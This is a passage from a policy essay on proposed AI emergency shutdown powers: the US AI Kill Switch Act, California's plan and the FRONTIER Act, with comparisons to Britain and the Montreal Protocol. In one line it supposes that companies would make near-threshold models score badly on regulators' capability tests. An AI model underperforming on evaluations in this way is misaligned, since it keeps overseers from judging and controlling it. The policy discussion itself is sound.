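A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for a week before the secretary's deadline to answer.

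Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would cost the same company $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

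In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it. He may then have a better chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

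Other federal proposals would apply earlier, while a company is still developing a model or preparing to release it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a federal power to block unsafe models.

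The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so Congress could limit California's plan before the state passes it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would put state safety laws for the most advanced models under federal control. One of the act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal law.

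### Britain's refusal

In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title refers to the argument that Britain could switch off its own AI and still be overrun by more powerful systems built in the United States.

This argument is reasonable against stopping AI development in one country, but weaker against an emergency power over models already in use. If a hosted model began to give British hospitals dangerous advice, an order to block it in Britain would protect British patients wherever the company had built it. An order could also stop a model running in a British data centre. Even with this power, Britain would still depend on US federal or Californian authorities to switch off a model on American servers.

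### Who decides, what goes off, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, so politicians may be under pressure to act before anyone has settled these questions.

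Who can order a shutdown matters partly because an official could use one to punish a company or help its rival. This worry is realistic, given the California court's ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. An official who could shut down a company's main product overnight could threaten to do so in any dispute, and the company might give in without receiving an order it could challenge in court.

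The proposals offer some protection against this. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to identify an incident on the list, consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and report to Congress. But all three officials serve the same president, and none of them could veto the order. The bill also shields companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but could leave outsiders unable to check the evidence. California's safeguards look stronger, because a judge could suspend a bad order and the state would have to lift any order once the danger had passed.

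A simple addition to either proposal would be a short public statement of reasons on the day of the order. The FAA published one when it grounded the 737 MAX. Officials could leave out details that would help an attacker and still name the model, the kind of danger and the condition for lifting the order.

The law's definition of the product determines what the order shuts off. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that run a covered system or build one into their own product, but only if they earn $500 million a year from it. If 40 small hosting companies each earned $10 million a year from the same open-weight model, none would be covered, although together they would earn $400 million and might serve millions of people. Under the bill, the secretary must update these definitions every year and consider how companies distribute their weights, so a later rule could include these hosting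 companies.

A shutdown can also cause harm. The op-ed in the Washington Examiner argues that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that lawmakers should concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. Under the bill, the secretary must consider the risk to infrastructure and the use of backups, which partly addresses this concern. A backup works only if someone has set it up and tested it beforehand, so resilience is better seen as a requirement for a safe shutdown than as an alternative to a kill switch.

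The proposals differ in how they balance the risk of shutting down a harmless model against the risk of acting too late. If officials must wait for an incident, they will rarely remove a harmless model, but they can't act until someone is hurt or the model is caught misbehaving. If they can act on a prediction, they may prevent a disaster, but they may also be wrong or pretend to be worried. A compromise would let weak evidence justify a short, partial restriction and require stronger evidence to extend it, so that a wrong decision would reduce service for a few days.

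### Agreement between rivals

All of these powers apply to one company at a time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order goes to the company whose system was involved in the incident, so the secretary could not use that incident to switch off a competitor's model with the same flaw. To withdraw a class of models, officials would have to issue a separate order to each company, and they could not reach companies in countries that refused to take part.

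Companies are unlikely to withdraw an advanced AI system by themselves, because any that moved first could lose customers to the others. If they agreed to withdraw their systems together, regulators could accuse them of breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict supply. They would probably want a government order or a legal exemption first.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with him, WLRN reported. President Trump dismissed the idea, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*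 (2026). Neither the calls nor the accord gives anyone the power to withdraw a model already in use.

A law banning a whole class of AI systems would also have to define that class. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A laboratory can tell whether a sample contains a CFC, but scientists do not agree on a test for whether a model matches human cognition. Companies whose models were close to the threshold would also have a strong reason to make them score badly on the regulator's test.

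The Montreal Protocol dealt with non-members by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, selling CFCs to them. They also banned certain imports from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits could be exempted, so the pressure fell on countries that kept using the chemicals. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries pay to phase out the chemicals.

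The effect of such measures grows with membership. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would gain $3 billion a year by keeping a class of AI models that others had given up, and that its foreign trade in chips and computing services is worth $10 billion a year. Staying out would cost it $1 billion a year if members accounted for 10 percent of that trade, and $6 billion if they accounted for 60 percent. It would do better to join once their share passed 30 percent. The Montreal Protocol started with substantial membership, because it could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it.

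An agreement on AI could use chips in a similar way, since a few allied countries control most of the supply. Members could refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to countries that kept running the banned models. But the United States would almost certainly have to join, and China already makes some chips itself. A country that expected a military advantage from the models might also accept a much larger loss of trade than one that only wanted cheap refrigerators.

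Members would find it harder to block products made with the banned models. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible because customs officers could not reliably tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. Software written by a banned AI model would present the same problem.
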